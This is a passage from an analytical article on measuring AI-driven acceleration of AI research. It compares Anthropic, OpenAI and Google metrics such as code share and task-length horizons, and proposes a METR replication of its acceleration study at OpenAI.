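In the September post, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The days-long projects are consistent with a 16-minute horizon because the horizon is for a high success rate and people step in during the longer projects. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028.

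### Numbers that can't be compared

Forecasters sometimes put the companies' figures next to each other as if they were readings from one instrument. They measure quite different things:

| Measure | Company | Latest figure | Why it is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of AECI | Anthropic | 1.9 times the old pace | Anthropic chose the tests, and the scores include unreleased models |
| Contributions to the codebase | Anthropic | Over 90% by Claude | Counts small and large changes alike |
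| Merged code per person per day | Anthropic | 8 times 2021–2024 | AI may write longer code for the same result |
| Research that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | 26% | Anthropic's models did the rating |
| Productivity reported by staff | Anthropic | 12 times | Quick opinions in informal polls |
| Length of real tasks at 80% success | OpenAI | About 16 minutes | Staff choose the tasks, and Naam adjusted the figure |
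| Length of real tasks at 80% success | Google | About 9 minutes | Covers one period, so it has no trend |
| Automated research intern | OpenAI | Reached in September 2026 | Reached or not reached, by OpenAI's own test |

One company could have Claude write 90% of its code in nine-minute pieces, with a person checking each one. Another could let AI write half its code but run for days unsupervised. The first would look further ahead on share of code and the second on task length, but neither number would measure how fast either company's models were improving.

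Even the two task lengths shouldn't be used to rank Google and OpenAI. If Google's researchers hand over harder problems, or are stricter about what counts as success, its figure will be lower even with the same model. The most promising comparison is how each company's own figure changes over time, measured the same way throughout.

### Repeating the study at OpenAI

The most useful next step would be for METR to repeat its AECI measurement at OpenAI, using the same tests for both companies and including unreleased models. OpenAI is the best choice because its trend changed in 2024, long before Anthropic's. If AI help is now nearly doubling the pace of research wherever developers have good agents, OpenAI's internal scores should have risen much faster since October 2025 than in the year before. Their pace should have stayed about the same if Anthropic was mostly catching up.

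METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a baseline starting in March 2024. For OpenAI, the same baseline would combine six months before reasoning models with thirteen months after them. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier improved by 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 after, which averages 11.5 over those nineteen months. If OpenAI then continued to improve at 14 points a year, it would appear to have accelerated by a factor of 1.2, even though its rate of progress hadn't changed since 2024. The OpenAI baseline should therefore start after September 2024. METR should also date every model by the end of its training, so that a slower release schedule doesn't look like slower progress.

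A study of the same size would probably be precise enough to distinguish no acceleration at OpenAI from acceleration like Anthropic's. If the uncertainty were proportionally as large as at Anthropic, the interval would typically be about 0.7 to 1.4 in the first case and about 1.4 to 2.6 in the second, so the two would barely touch. But the Anthropic estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's choices of method, a wider range than either interval, so METR would have to settle those choices before seeing OpenAI's scores.

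A result near 2 would be good evidence that the acceleration wasn't unique to Anthropic, and forecasters could assume a similar acceleration for other developers with similar tools. It wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, because both companies might have found the same better training method. If the result were near 1, forecasters would have to treat the acceleration as specific to Anthropic, and it would bring frontier milestones forward only while Anthropic stayed ahead and kept up its pace.
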